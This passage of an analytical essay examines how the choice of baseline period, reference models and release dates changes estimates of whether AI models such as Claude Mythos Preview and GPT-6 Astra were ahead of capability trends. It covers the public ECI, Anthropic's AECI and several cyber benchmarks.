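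But LLaMA-65B was not the best rival on MMLU, and GPT-4's score is unusually uncertain. Its interval is 9.3 points wide, which equals eight months of progress at the recent frontier pace of 14 points a year, or about a year and a half at 6 points a year, Epoch AI's rate for models without reasoning. The bottom of the interval is below the score of Llama 3-70B, from April 2024. The top is above the 129.3 that Epoch AI gave the November 2024 version of GPT-4o in an earlier edition of the index. GPT-4 was clearly better than the models people could use before it, but the evidence is too uncertain to support a claim as precise as "six months ahead of trend".

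## Did Claude Mythos Preview jump ahead of trend?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners. It was then four to five months ahead of the trend in Anthropic's earlier models, but only about two months ahead of the trend in the best models from all laboratories. Both figures depend on estimates of the model's ECI score, because Epoch AI's September table doesn't include one.

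### Anthropic's test for a bend

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview introduced the AECI and a test for acceleration. Anthropic built the index by combining Epoch AI's public scores with its own results, covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have scores on both public and internal benchmarks, which is another reason not to compare AECI scores with public ECI scores.

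The trend includes only Claude models, and only those that scored higher than every earlier Claude. If a model can run at several levels of effort, Anthropic uses its highest score. It then fits a line with one bend and calculates the slope ratio, the later slope divided by the earlier one. Anthropic ran the test three times, placing the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The lowest and highest ratios were:

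| Bend placed at | AECI points a year before | AECI points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The ratio more than doubles between the rows, even though Mythos Preview's score is the same in both. To see why, suppose that a new model is r points above the old line, which has slope b, and that the bend comes T years before the model's release. A line that leaves the old trend at the bend and ends at the new model's score rises bT + r points in that time, so

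slope ratio = (bT + r) / bT = 1 + (r/b) / T

Since r/b is the model's lead in time, the slope ratio is the lead divided by the time since the bend, plus one. A five-month lead gives a ratio of 3.5 if the bend was two months ago, and 1.4 if it was a year ago. A laboratory can therefore get a high ratio by releasing two models close together, even if the second has only a modest lead.

Anthropic's fits don't match this formula exactly, and the steepest one is hard to reconcile with the scores. A slope of 67.4 points a year means a gain of 11 points in the 61 days between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's chart, the two models appear to score about 153 and 161, a difference of 8 points. That would be 48 points a year, about three times the earlier pace. The card's description of the method doesn't explain the discrepancy.

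Anthropic cautions that Mythos Preview's score has large error bars because most benchmarks are too easy for the model. It is most uncertain about which benchmarks to include, since a different reasonable selection could raise or lower the score. It also says it doesn't know whether the steeper trend will continue. Ho and colleagues, whose method Anthropic adapted, note that they considered only a single breakpoint and that real accelerations might be more continuous.

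### Opus 4.7 was back on the old line

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged that Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview.

The system card for Opus 4.7 makes a simpler comparison. Anthropic fitted one straight line through eight record-setting Claude models, ending with Opus 4.6. The line rises about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the line, or five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above it, or less than a month ahead, which Anthropic considers within the error bars.

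Opus 4.7 is also on the old trend line when measured by public scores. It scores 155.9 in Epoch AI's September table. A least-squares line through the nine Claude models that each set a new best score for Anthropic, from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6, reaches 155.8 on Opus 4.7's release date.

The slope ratio excludes this result because Anthropic counts only models that set a record, and Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview's public ECI score is about 161, Anthropic's best score rose 36 points a year between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but a line through those two models and Opus 4.7 rises only 16 points a year, compared with 14 before.

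Leaving out Opus 4.7 is reasonable if the aim is to track Anthropic's best model. But the steep slope then depends on one model, and later models that fall short of it can't count as evidence against the bend.

### Estimates on the public index

*How good is Mythos?* compares Mythos Preview with models from all laboratories. Since Epoch AI had published no score, the essay estimates one in three ways:

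| Method | Estimated ECI | Months ahead of the frontier trend | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's code, with the benchmarks that Anthropic also reported | 160.35 | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| The same, with one coding benchmark replaced and a few tests added | 161.5 | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Conversion from the AECI | 161 | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |

The trend line leaves out Mythos Preview itself, as well as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which came out later in April.

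The essay replaces the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, on which Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, ten months ahead of trend. OpenAI had found that at least 16.4% of the benchmark's problems were faulty, mostly because the tests rejected valid solutions. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score at most 83.6%, so Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of the faulty ones. According to the essay, it had probably memorised some answers. Anthropic doesn't think memorisation is the main explanation for the model's gains.

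The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, draws its public problems from code that is less likely to be in training data. Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of trend on SWE-bench Pro, and removing that benchmark would lower the 161.5 estimate by 0.9 points. However, Anthropic's memorisation detector gave a higher median probability of memorisation for SWE-bench Pro (42%) than for SWE-bench Verified (35%), so either SWE-bench Pro has the same problem or the detector is unreliable.

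The model's lead was smaller outside coding. It was 1.2 months ahead of trend on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and 1.6 months ahead when it could use tools. On OSWorld, which tests computer use, it was on trend.

The 160.35 estimate is probably the fairest for comparing models across laboratories. It includes the suspect SWE-bench Verified score, but it is based only on benchmarks that Epoch AI also uses for other models. The 161.5 estimate is based on a different set of benchmarks from the one used for the other models.

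The estimates are close enough that the choice doesn't change the conclusion. GPT-5.5 Pro came out 16 days after the announcement and has a measured score of 161.7. It was also about two months ahead of the frontier trend as it stood before Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview wasn't exceptional even for that month.

### Both trend lines on one index

The table puts Anthropic's line and the frontier line on the same index, the public ECI, to isolate the effect of the reference set. Both lines are least-squares fits to Epoch AI's September scores, and the frontier line is the one used earlier for Muse Spark. Mythos Preview's score is the essay's range of 160.35 to 161.5.

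| Baseline | Slope (points a year) | Expected score on 7 April | Mythos Preview's residual | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own lineage | 14.0 | 155.4 | +4.9 to +6.1 | +4.2 to +5.2 |
| Cross-laboratory frontier | 13.4 | 158.8 | +1.6 to +2.7 | +1.4 to +2.4 |

The difference is the 3.4-point gap between the two lines, which existed before Mythos Preview came out. It accounts for more than half of the model's lead over Anthropic's own trend.

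Anthropic's line starts in February 2024 and the frontier line in September 2024. Starting both in September raises Anthropic's expected score by only 0.2 points.

The choice of index also matters little. Against Anthropic's earlier models, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead on the AECI and four to five months ahead on the public ECI. Anthropic might tune its models to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their AECI scores, but the effect on this comparison was probably no more than about a month.

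Mythos Preview's lead over Anthropic's trend is unlikely to be ordinary scatter, because all three estimates are above the 90% prediction interval for Anthropic's next record-setting model, which ran from about 152.4 to 158.4. Even if Mythos Preview was a month behind the frontier trend, as at the bottom of the essay's range, it would still have been about two months ahead of Anthropic's. Its lead over the frontier trend is much less certain, because all three estimates fall within Epoch AI's 90% interval for that week, which ran from about 156.7 to 164.2.

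These estimates are comparable only with ECI scores from about the same time. Opus 4.6's score hardly changed between the essay and the September table, but Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*, which uses a later edition of the index, scores Opus 4.6 at 156 and Opus 4.7 at 157, about a point higher than in September. Comparing an old estimate for Mythos Preview with the new scores would shorten its lead by nearly a month.

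### Was it the first Claude to look like a break?

A trend test is less informative if every new model appears to break the trend when it comes out. Anthropic checked for this by refitting its index at each past release date using only the data available then, but the card doesn't give the results.

Public scores allow a simpler version of the check. The table compares each Claude model that set a new best for Anthropic with a line through the earlier ones, starting from Claude 3 Opus. It uses the September scores throughout.

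| Model | Release | Months ahead of Anthropic's trend at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | +3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | −1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | −1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | −0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | +2.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | +4.2 to +5.2 |

Mythos Preview has the largest lead, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, would also have looked like a break from the trend. It was more than three months ahead of a line based on just three models. The next three models to set a record were all slightly behind trend, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead in 2025 didn't mark the start of a faster pace.

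Opus 4.6 was also ahead of trend, by two and a half months. This could mean that Anthropic had started to speed up before Mythos Preview, but two models in a row above the trend line are weak evidence when errors in the scores are this large.

### Did Anthropic only catch up?

The technologist Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's AECI scores to the public scale and plotted them alongside models from other laboratories. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*, Naam concluded that Mythos Preview broke Anthropic's own trend but wasn't an acceleration for the field. Claude models had gone from well behind OpenAI's to narrowly ahead.

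The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about rapid AI progress, cited the same chart when he wrote that Mythos Preview was "not actually far off trend" (Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, 2026). His article adds no separate estimate, so it isn't independent support for Naam's result.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Benjamin Todd writes that Mythos Preview appears to be on trend on the public ECI, but appears to represent six months of progress in two months on the AECI. His best guess is that the AECI contains more coding tasks and more agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions, while the public index gives more weight to advanced mathematics. He trusts the AECI more because he thinks agentic coding matters more for whether AI can speed up its own development.

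A reader replied that both results come from the same AECI scores, because Naam had only converted them. The reader is right that Naam's chart can't show a disagreement between indexes, but Naam did change which models were compared.

"Six months of progress in two" also describes a gain over Opus 4.6, not a lead over the trend. It would put Mythos Preview four months further ahead of trend than Opus 4.6 was.

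Todd mentions a possible error in the conversion. He had heard that Anthropic set the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, when Epoch AI's convention uses the June version. If so, and if Naam's chart didn't fully correct for it, his estimate of about 161 would be slightly too high. The error wouldn't affect Anthropic's own comparison, because a lead in months doesn't depend on the scale. The regression in *How good is Mythos?* should also correct for it, and the essay's first estimate doesn't use AECI scores.

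METR's time horizons don't help much in deciding between the readings. Todd used the AECI score to estimate that Mythos Preview would have a 50% time horizon of around 40 hours, but the longest task in METR's suite takes 30 hours.

There are two good replies to the catch-up argument. The first is that Anthropic's bend is real regardless of what other laboratories were doing. Its best model improved faster than one would expect from its earlier models, and the public ECI supports this.

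The other reply comes from Mowshowitz, who prefers to compare Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models and considers it a break in their trend. He thinks those models scored poorly on the ECI partly because they were weak on the kinds of test it contains, and he expects Mythos Preview to have the same weaknesses. If it stops underperforming anyway, he argues, people should raise their expectations of later Claude models. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, questioned whether Naam's analysis was meaningful.

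Mowshowitz's argument is sound for forecasting Anthropic's next models. It can't show that the field sped up, because a persistent weakness on the ECI would have lowered Anthropic's earlier scores without affecting the frontier. Anthropic has good evidence that Mythos Preview was well above the company's previous trend. Naam and *How good is Mythos?* present good evidence that the best AI available anywhere was close to its expected level. These findings are compatible, and neither is evidence of a lasting change in pace.

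### Three dates for one model

Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. Customers got a model of the same class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. With the trend lines and the estimated score unchanged, the date has this effect:

| Date given to Mythos Preview | Months ahead of Anthropic's trend | Months ahead of the frontier trend |
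|---|---|---|
| 24 February, first internal use | 5.6 to 6.6 | 2.8 to 3.8 |
| 7 April, announcement and limited access | 4.2 to 5.2 | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| 9 June, general release of Fable 5 | 2.1 to 3.1 | −0.7 to 0.3 |

On any of these dates, Mythos Preview is ahead of Anthropic's trend. Its lead over the frontier disappears if it is dated to June.

The February row overstates the lead. Unless otherwise noted, the scores in the system card are for the final version of the model, but staff received the first early version on 24 February. Assigning the final version's scores to that date repeats the mistake of plotting the released o3 at the date of its preview. The row also compares an internal date for Mythos Preview with public release dates for every other model.

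April is a fair date for comparing progress inside laboratories if other models also spend about six weeks in internal use before release. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, suspects that the delay before Mythos Preview's evaluation was longer than usual. If so, the model's lead by training date would be somewhat larger than the April row shows.

The June row dates Mythos Preview most like the other models on the trend lines, which are dated by general availability. But Fable 5 is a different model. Anthropic describes it as one of two configurations of a new model, with safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos Preview therefore has no general availability date, and 9 June is only when Anthropic's customers could use a model of its class. Customers willing to switch to OpenAI could use GPT-5.5 Pro, which has a similar ECI score, on 23 April.

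The slope ratio is even more sensitive to Mythos Preview's date than the lead in months is. Anthropic's steepest slope covers only 61 days, and Todd notes that the period would be three months if the full release took another month. Dating the model four weeks later lengthens the period to 89 days, so the same gain gives a slope 31% lower and the ratio falls from 4.3 to 2.9. The model's lead falls by less than a month.

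Moving the date to 9 June halves the slope and reduces the ratio to about 2.1. Moving it to 24 February, 19 days after Opus 4.6's release, raises the slope to 216 points a year, nearly 14 times the earlier pace. Because the ratio can range from about 2 to 14 depending on the date, it is very weak evidence of how fast Anthropic was improving.

### Should a larger model be above the line?

Mowshowitz argues that Mythos Preview should be above the old trend line because it is larger than Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models, so it benefits from its size as well as from the several months of improved methods that any new model gets. He doesn't consider it a break in trend once both are taken into account. But he thinks Anthropic's renewed ability to make larger models useful is effectively a break in itself.

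The evidence about size is indirect. Todd reports that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, which suggests it is about five times larger. Prices also reflect demand and profit margins, so the estimate is rough.

Mowshowitz treats Opus 4.7 as a test of his explanation. The model came out at almost the same time as Mythos Preview but belonged to an existing size tier, and its score was almost exactly on the old trend line. If the two models benefited from the same methods, the difference between their scores measures the effect of the larger tier. The difference is about 4.8 points on the AECI and between 4.4 and 5.6 points on the public ECI, where it equals four to five months of progress.

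An effect of that size is plausible given earlier differences between Anthropic's tiers. Claude 3 Opus scored 6.7 points higher than Claude 3 Sonnet, and Opus 4 scored 0.7 points higher than Sonnet 4, with both models in each pair released on the same day. Opus 4.6 scored 2.8 points higher than Sonnet 4.6, which came out twelve days later. These differences range from almost nothing to about half a year of progress. The estimate for Mythos Preview is towards the top of that range, though the 6.7-point difference comes from 2024 scores with very wide error bars.

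The old line runs through models of two sizes, Sonnet and Opus, but that mix doesn't explain Mythos Preview's lead. A line through only the five record-setting Opus models reaches 155.6 on 7 April, almost the same as the 155.4 from the full lineage.

A more serious problem is that Opus 4.7 may not be a clean comparison. If Anthropic trained it on Mythos Preview's outputs, Opus 4.7 might have been below the trend line without them, and the difference between the two models would understate the effect of size. The two models may also have been built with different methods. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify in Mythos Preview to human research advances but has not published the details. Those advances may have made the larger model worthwhile, or they may have improved it in ways that did not benefit Opus 4.7.

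The model was still ahead of trend, even though its size explains why. A partner choosing a model in April got the higher score whatever its cause. The cause matters more for forecasting because, as Todd points out, an unusually large increase in training compute brings future capabilities forward, and a laboratory can't keep increasing compute at that rate. He thinks the most plausible explanations are the increase in compute and a statistical fluke, in which he includes Anthropic catching up. He thinks it less likely that AI had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to cause the jump, or that models had learned general agentic skills that would lead to ever faster progress.

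A one-off gain from a new size tier should leave Anthropic's best models about five points above the old trend line, whereas a faster pace would keep widening the gap. Opus 4.7 can't show which happened, because it belonged to a smaller tier and came out only seven weeks after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview, which left little time for Mythos Preview to speed up Opus 4.7's development. The next Claude, Opus 4.8, can't show it either, because Anthropic reported on 28 May that it didn't surpass Mythos Preview.

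## How far back should the trend line reach?

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Epoch AI gave it an ECI score of 167. That puts the model about six weeks ahead of the trend in reasoning models, but more than three years ahead of the trend in models without reasoning. The expected score depends on how fast models improved during the baseline period, and they improved much more slowly in the earlier period.

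### Two rates of progress

Epoch AI fits separate trend lines to models with and without reasoning. Record-setting reasoning models have gained 14.2 points a year since September 2024. The best models without reasoning gained 6.4 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which is as much as the reasoning models gain in about five and a half months.

The table compares GPT-6 Astra with both lines and with three more lines through every model that led the index, whether or not it was a reasoning model. All the lines except the first run up to June 2026.

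| Baseline | Models | Slope (points a year) | Expected score on 3 September 2026 | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning records, March 2023 to February 2025 | 10 | 6.4 | 145.2 | 41 |
| Reasoning records, from September 2024 | 13 | 14.2 | 165.3 | 1.4 |
| All records, from GPT-4 (March 2023) | 18 | 13.6 | 164.3 | 2.4 |
| All records, from Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 17 | 15.8 | 166.6 | 0.3 |
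| All records, from GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 | 16.7 | 166.7 | 0.2 |

Moving the start of the line by more than two years changes GPT-6 Astra's lead by only about two months, as long as the line continues to the present. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a new record-holder on that date ran from 162.0 to 170.8, and half a point of rounding in GPT-6 Astra's score changes its lead by about two weeks.

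The 41-month lead is measured against the slower trend line, whose last data point is from February 2025. Epoch AI treats every later model as a reasoning model, so this line gets no new points and has to be extended eighteen months to reach GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5, whose modest gains disappointed many people, was already 22 months ahead of the same line. A lead over this line mostly measures how much the field has gained since reasoning models arrived, so it is little help in judging any one release.

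### How much depends on GPT-4?

The slower line starts at GPT-4 because Epoch AI considers it the first truly frontier model in its standard data, which begins in 2023. The next record came 352 days later, and the other nine models on the line all came out within a year of one another. GPT-4 is so much earlier than the rest that raising its score by one point would lower the slope by more than 0.4 points a year.

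| Treatment of GPT-4 | Slope of the non-reasoning line | Reasoning slope divided by this slope | GPT-6 Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated March 2023, with its score of 126.2 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 3 years 5 months |
| Left out | 10.8 | 1.3 | 1 year 3 months |
| Dated August 2022, when OpenAI finished training it | 4.6 | 3.1 | 5 years 6 months |
| Score at the bottom of its 90% interval (120.8) | 8.8 | 1.6 | 2 years |
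| Score at the top of its 90% interval (130.1) | 4.7 | 3.0 | 5 years 4 months |

The rate of progress more than doubled, tripled, or rose by a third when reasoning models arrived, depending on how one treats this single model. The reasoning line changes much less when its first model, o1-mini, is left out, with its slope falling only from 14.2 to 13.9.

The August 2022 row is the easiest to reject, because it uses a training date for GPT-4 and release dates for the other nine models.

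It's harder to choose between the first two rows. The best score rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4, then the best non-reasoning models gained 11.1 points in the next twelve months. A slope of 6.4 averages the two years and doesn't describe either well. Leaving out GPT-4 removes the slow year, even though nobody released a clearly better model that year. But keeping it makes the measured pace of the field depend heavily on how far ahead OpenAI was in March 2023.

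The same choice would have mattered even more in September 2024, when o1-mini came out with a score of 136.6. Five models had led the index by then. A line through all five, using today's scores, rises 2.3 points a year and puts o1-mini more than three years ahead of trend. Without GPT-4, the line rises 11.5 points a year and puts o1-mini four months ahead. Neither line was a good guide, because the first depends on GPT-4 and the second covers only four models released within sixteen weeks.

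### A jump as well as a faster pace

Part of the change doesn't depend on GPT-4, because Epoch AI's reasoning line starts almost five points above its non-reasoning line with or without that model. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line was at 132.6, or 132.4 if GPT-4 is left out.

This jump can distort a line that starts before it and ends after it. The line through all records since Claude 3 Opus rises 15.8 points a year, faster than both the non-reasoning line without GPT-4 (10.8) and the reasoning line (14.2). It is steeper because it includes a one-off gain as part of the regular pace. Anyone who forecasts from that line is assuming that similar jumps will keep happening.

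Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several kinds of curve by fitting them to early data and checking how well they predicted later models. It used three measures of capability: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall. On all three measures, they showed a one-off jump followed by progress about two to three times as fast as before. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data can't determine an exact growth rate.

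The fourth measure, an index based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. On this measure, a baseline from before reasoning models would give about the same expected score as one from after them.

Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML V2 may not reward what laboratories have been training for, because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. The record also covers only about a year before reasoning models, which may be too short to reveal a change. The three measures on which progress did speed up mainly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. A steep recent trend on the ECI may therefore be a poor guide to progress on work that is harder to check.

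### Does a longer record help?

Starting the trend line before GPT-4 should reduce the influence of any one model. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 by accepting older models with fewer benchmark scores. It found that the frontier rose 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40%, but six months later, in October 2024.

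GPT-4 affects the slope much less in this longer record because the record includes models from both before and after it. Six models set a record between December 2021 and the bend. A least-squares line through them rises 9.0 points a year with GPT-4 and 8.1 without it.

But the early models create a similar problem. The best score rose 14.6 points in just over three months, from 104.0 for DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 to 118.6 for GPT-3.5 in March 2022. Starting the line at GPT-3.5 instead of Gopher cuts the slope from 9.0 to 4.1. Both scores are also very uncertain, with 90% intervals of 82 to 110 for Gopher and 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5.

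Epoch AI advises caution with scores for models from before 2023, but says excluding those models doesn't substantially change its conclusions. Its analyses agree that the ECI has risen faster since 2024. The size of the change is much less certain, because estimates of the earlier pace depend on a few old models with poor data.

Extending the baseline to older models makes the estimated pace of progress more precise if that pace has stayed constant, but biases the estimate if the pace has changed. For GPT-6 Astra, the reasoning-era line is a reasonable compromise because it covers almost two years and thirteen models without spanning the jump at the start of that era.

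### Should an outlier join the baseline?

Analysts also have to choose where the baseline ends. Claude Mythos Preview was four to five months ahead of the trend in Anthropic's earlier models, so including it in the baseline makes the next Claude look less impressive.

Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.7 against a straight line that ended with Opus 4.6. In June 2026, it described the AI research capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 as on trend, but its summary doesn't list the models used to draw the trend line.

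The old line would have given a different result, with Mythos 5 roughly three months ahead of trend. Mythos Preview's AECI score in April was about 161, which was 5.8 points above the line. The line rises 13.6 points a year, so it would have reached about 157.5 when Mythos 5 came out, and Mythos 5 scored about 161.3. The difference may be because Anthropic added Mythos Preview to the line, because scores shifted when it refitted the index, or because it considers three months close enough to count as on trend.

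Public ECI scores show how much the result depends on including Mythos Preview, which has an estimated score of 161, in the baseline. The table uses Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and Claude Opus 5, which came out on 24 July.

| Claude models in the baseline | Slope (points a year) | Fable 5, months ahead | Opus 5, months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine record-setters from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6 | 14.0 | +4.0 | +1.7 |
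| The same nine and Mythos Preview | 15.1 | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| The same nine, Mythos Preview and Fable 5 | 15.6 | – | −0.6 |
| Only Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | 29.9 | −1.3 | −3.2 |

Fable 5 could therefore be described as four months ahead of Anthropic's trend or one month behind it. The last row is the least reliable because it uses only three models and assumes that the fast progress of early 2026 would continue. Opus 5 is close to trend in the two rows between the extremes. The choice of models for the line still matters because Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 again includes a section on the AECI trajectory.

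There is a good case for adding Mythos Preview to the baseline. It set a record for Anthropic, and the baseline includes every earlier Claude that did so from Claude 3 Opus onwards. Leaving out a model because its score was surprisingly high would make the line too low and credit its successors with progress that had already happened. The main objections are that Mythos Preview's public score is only an estimate and that most customers could never use the model, which matters if the trend is meant to show what customers could buy.

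However, adding every outlier to the baseline can hide an acceleration. If Anthropic's pace doubled for good, each new model would raise the trend line, and after a few releases new models would be on trend. That result would correctly describe the new pace but no longer show that the pace had changed.

Keeping a copy of the old line avoids this problem, because a lasting acceleration would show up as a growing gap. Mythos Preview was 4.9 to 6.1 points above the line that ends with Opus 4.6, and Fable 5 was 4.6 points above it in June. This fits a one-off gain better than a lasting acceleration, but the evidence is weak because the two models came out only nine weeks apart and their scores have errors of about three points.

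Adding an outlier changes the cross-laboratory frontier much less. Including Mythos Preview in the reasoning-era line raises the expected score for GPT-6 Astra by only 0.3 points and reduces its lead from 1.4 months to 1.2. The frontier has more models than Anthropic's lineage, and Mythos Preview was already closer to it.

### Cyber capability

The period is especially hard to choose for cybersecurity, where estimates of the pace of progress have changed quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber capability from 8 months to 4.7 months before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out, and both models exceeded both trends.

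To see how much the revision can matter, suppose the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles three times in the year up to a new release. A doubling time of 8 months predicts only 1.5 doublings in that year, which would put the new model 12 months ahead of trend. A doubling time of 4.7 months predicts about 2.6, which would put it only two months ahead.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster of the two estimated trends, so the choice of trend affects only how far ahead the models were.

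Other estimates for the same two models differ more sharply. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and compared both models with a straight trend line that begins in early 2025. *How good is Mythos?* fitted a separate trend to each of several benchmarks, using only models released before Mythos Preview, and pooled the results.

| Estimate | Mythos Preview, months ahead | GPT-5.5, months ahead |
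|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's cyber index | 7 (90% interval 3 to 13) | 3 (90% interval 1 to 5) |
| *How good is Mythos?* | 0.75 (90th percentile 2.6) | 1.36 (90th percentile 4.8) |

A difference in period can't explain most of this. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a slower or faster trend line would move both models' leads in the same direction. But the two estimates for GPT-5.5 are fairly close, while those for Mythos Preview are more than six months apart. The two sets of estimates also differ on which model was further ahead. Most of the difference must come from something that affects Mythos Preview more than GPT-5.5.

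One likely cause is that the two analyses used results from different versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from the stronger version that partners received in April, and says the early one was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. Some of the first outside tests used the early version. Epoch AI attributes to it a result on CTI-REALM, Microsoft's test of how well models write rules for detecting attacks. *How good is Mythos?* relies on a Microsoft result from the same family of tests.

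Later testing changed the result on one of AISI's simulated networks. *How good is Mythos?* appeared about four weeks after the announcement and reported that no model had completed Cooling Tower, the harder of two simulated attacks. AISI later found that the April version completed it in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed each time. Epoch AI couldn't add this result to its index because AISI hadn't published the average number of steps completed.

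The two analyses also used different benchmarks. Much of Mythos Preview's lead on Epoch AI's index comes from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. These tests were new and still had room for higher scores. *How good is Mythos?* didn't include them. It also took the median across benchmarks, which limits the effect of a very large gain on one or two tests. A median is useful for describing typical progress but can miss a real jump in one skill.

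The clearest disagreement over a single test is about CyberGym, in which models write code that crashes a program by exploiting a described flaw. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, and *How good is Mythos?* treats the near tie as its strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI thinks the test is essentially saturated. Some of the flaw descriptions are too vague, and the instructions don't make clear that models must use the specified flaw. When any crash counts, frontier models succeed at least 95% of the time. If Epoch AI is right, CyberGym can't show much difference between the two models.

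Few cyber tests have a long record, so they also offer little choice of period. On The Last Ones, AISI's easier simulated attack, *How good is Mythos?* couldn't fit a trend to each model's best attempt, because older models mostly had fewer attempts or a smaller budget of tokens (the units of text that a model processes). It did fit a trend to the average number of steps completed, and Mythos Preview was slightly ahead of it, but there were only a handful of earlier results. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 then finished in two of ten. Counting only complete successes makes Mythos Preview look like a sudden break because it leaves out partial progress, such as the best attempt by Claude Opus 4.6, which had already reached step 28.

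For turning flaws into attacks, Epoch AI's estimate is more convincing because it uses harder tests and the version of Mythos Preview that partners received. Its interval is wide, but even the lower end is three months ahead of trend. There is much less evidence of a jump in finding flaws.

Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and 262% in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with a large increase in spending. Anthropic had promised partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models to search their software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. A fixed 2025 baseline also doesn't account for any increase that was already under way.

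Results from curl, which is widely used and heavily audited software, support the more cautious view. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools to search the code. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and produced four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

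## Which baseline suits which decision?

The right baseline depends on what someone will do with the answer. A company deciding how quickly to patch its software needs to know what attackers can do that they couldn't before, regardless of which lab made the model. A lab that suspects AI is speeding up its research needs to know whether its own pace has changed.

| Question | Models in the baseline | Date to use |
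|---|---|---|
| Has one laboratory's research sped up? | Its own earlier models | End of training |
| What can attackers, defenders or customers newly do? | The best models from any laboratory that the group could already use | Start of the group's access |
| How high will the next record be, and when will it come? | Record-setting models from all laboratories | Any type, if it is the same for every model |

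### Why these matches

To test whether a laboratory's research has sped up, a new model needs to be compared with that laboratory's earlier models, because rivals' scores don't show how fast the laboratory used to work. The comparison needs to use training dates, because release dates also depend on testing, safeguards and commercial timing.

Even with the right dates, a new model's score reflects only the research that went into building it. Anthropic noted that if AI contributed to Claude Mythos Preview's gains, the help came from earlier models. Any research speedup from Mythos Preview itself would show up only in models that Anthropic developed after its staff began using it in February 2026.

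For questions about access, the frontier can differ between groups. Claude Fable 5 became generally available in June, but its safeguards pass cybersecurity requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. As a result, Anthropic found that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. A chart of what the public can do in cybersecurity should show Fable 5 at that level unless someone breaks the safeguards, which Anthropic considers extremely difficult but not impossible. Vetted partners got the same model without those safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, so what they can do belongs on a separate chart.

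Some decisions about access don't need a trend, because a model that arrives on schedule can still be dangerous. GPT-6 Astra was only about six weeks ahead of the frontier trend, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI describes a model at that level as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

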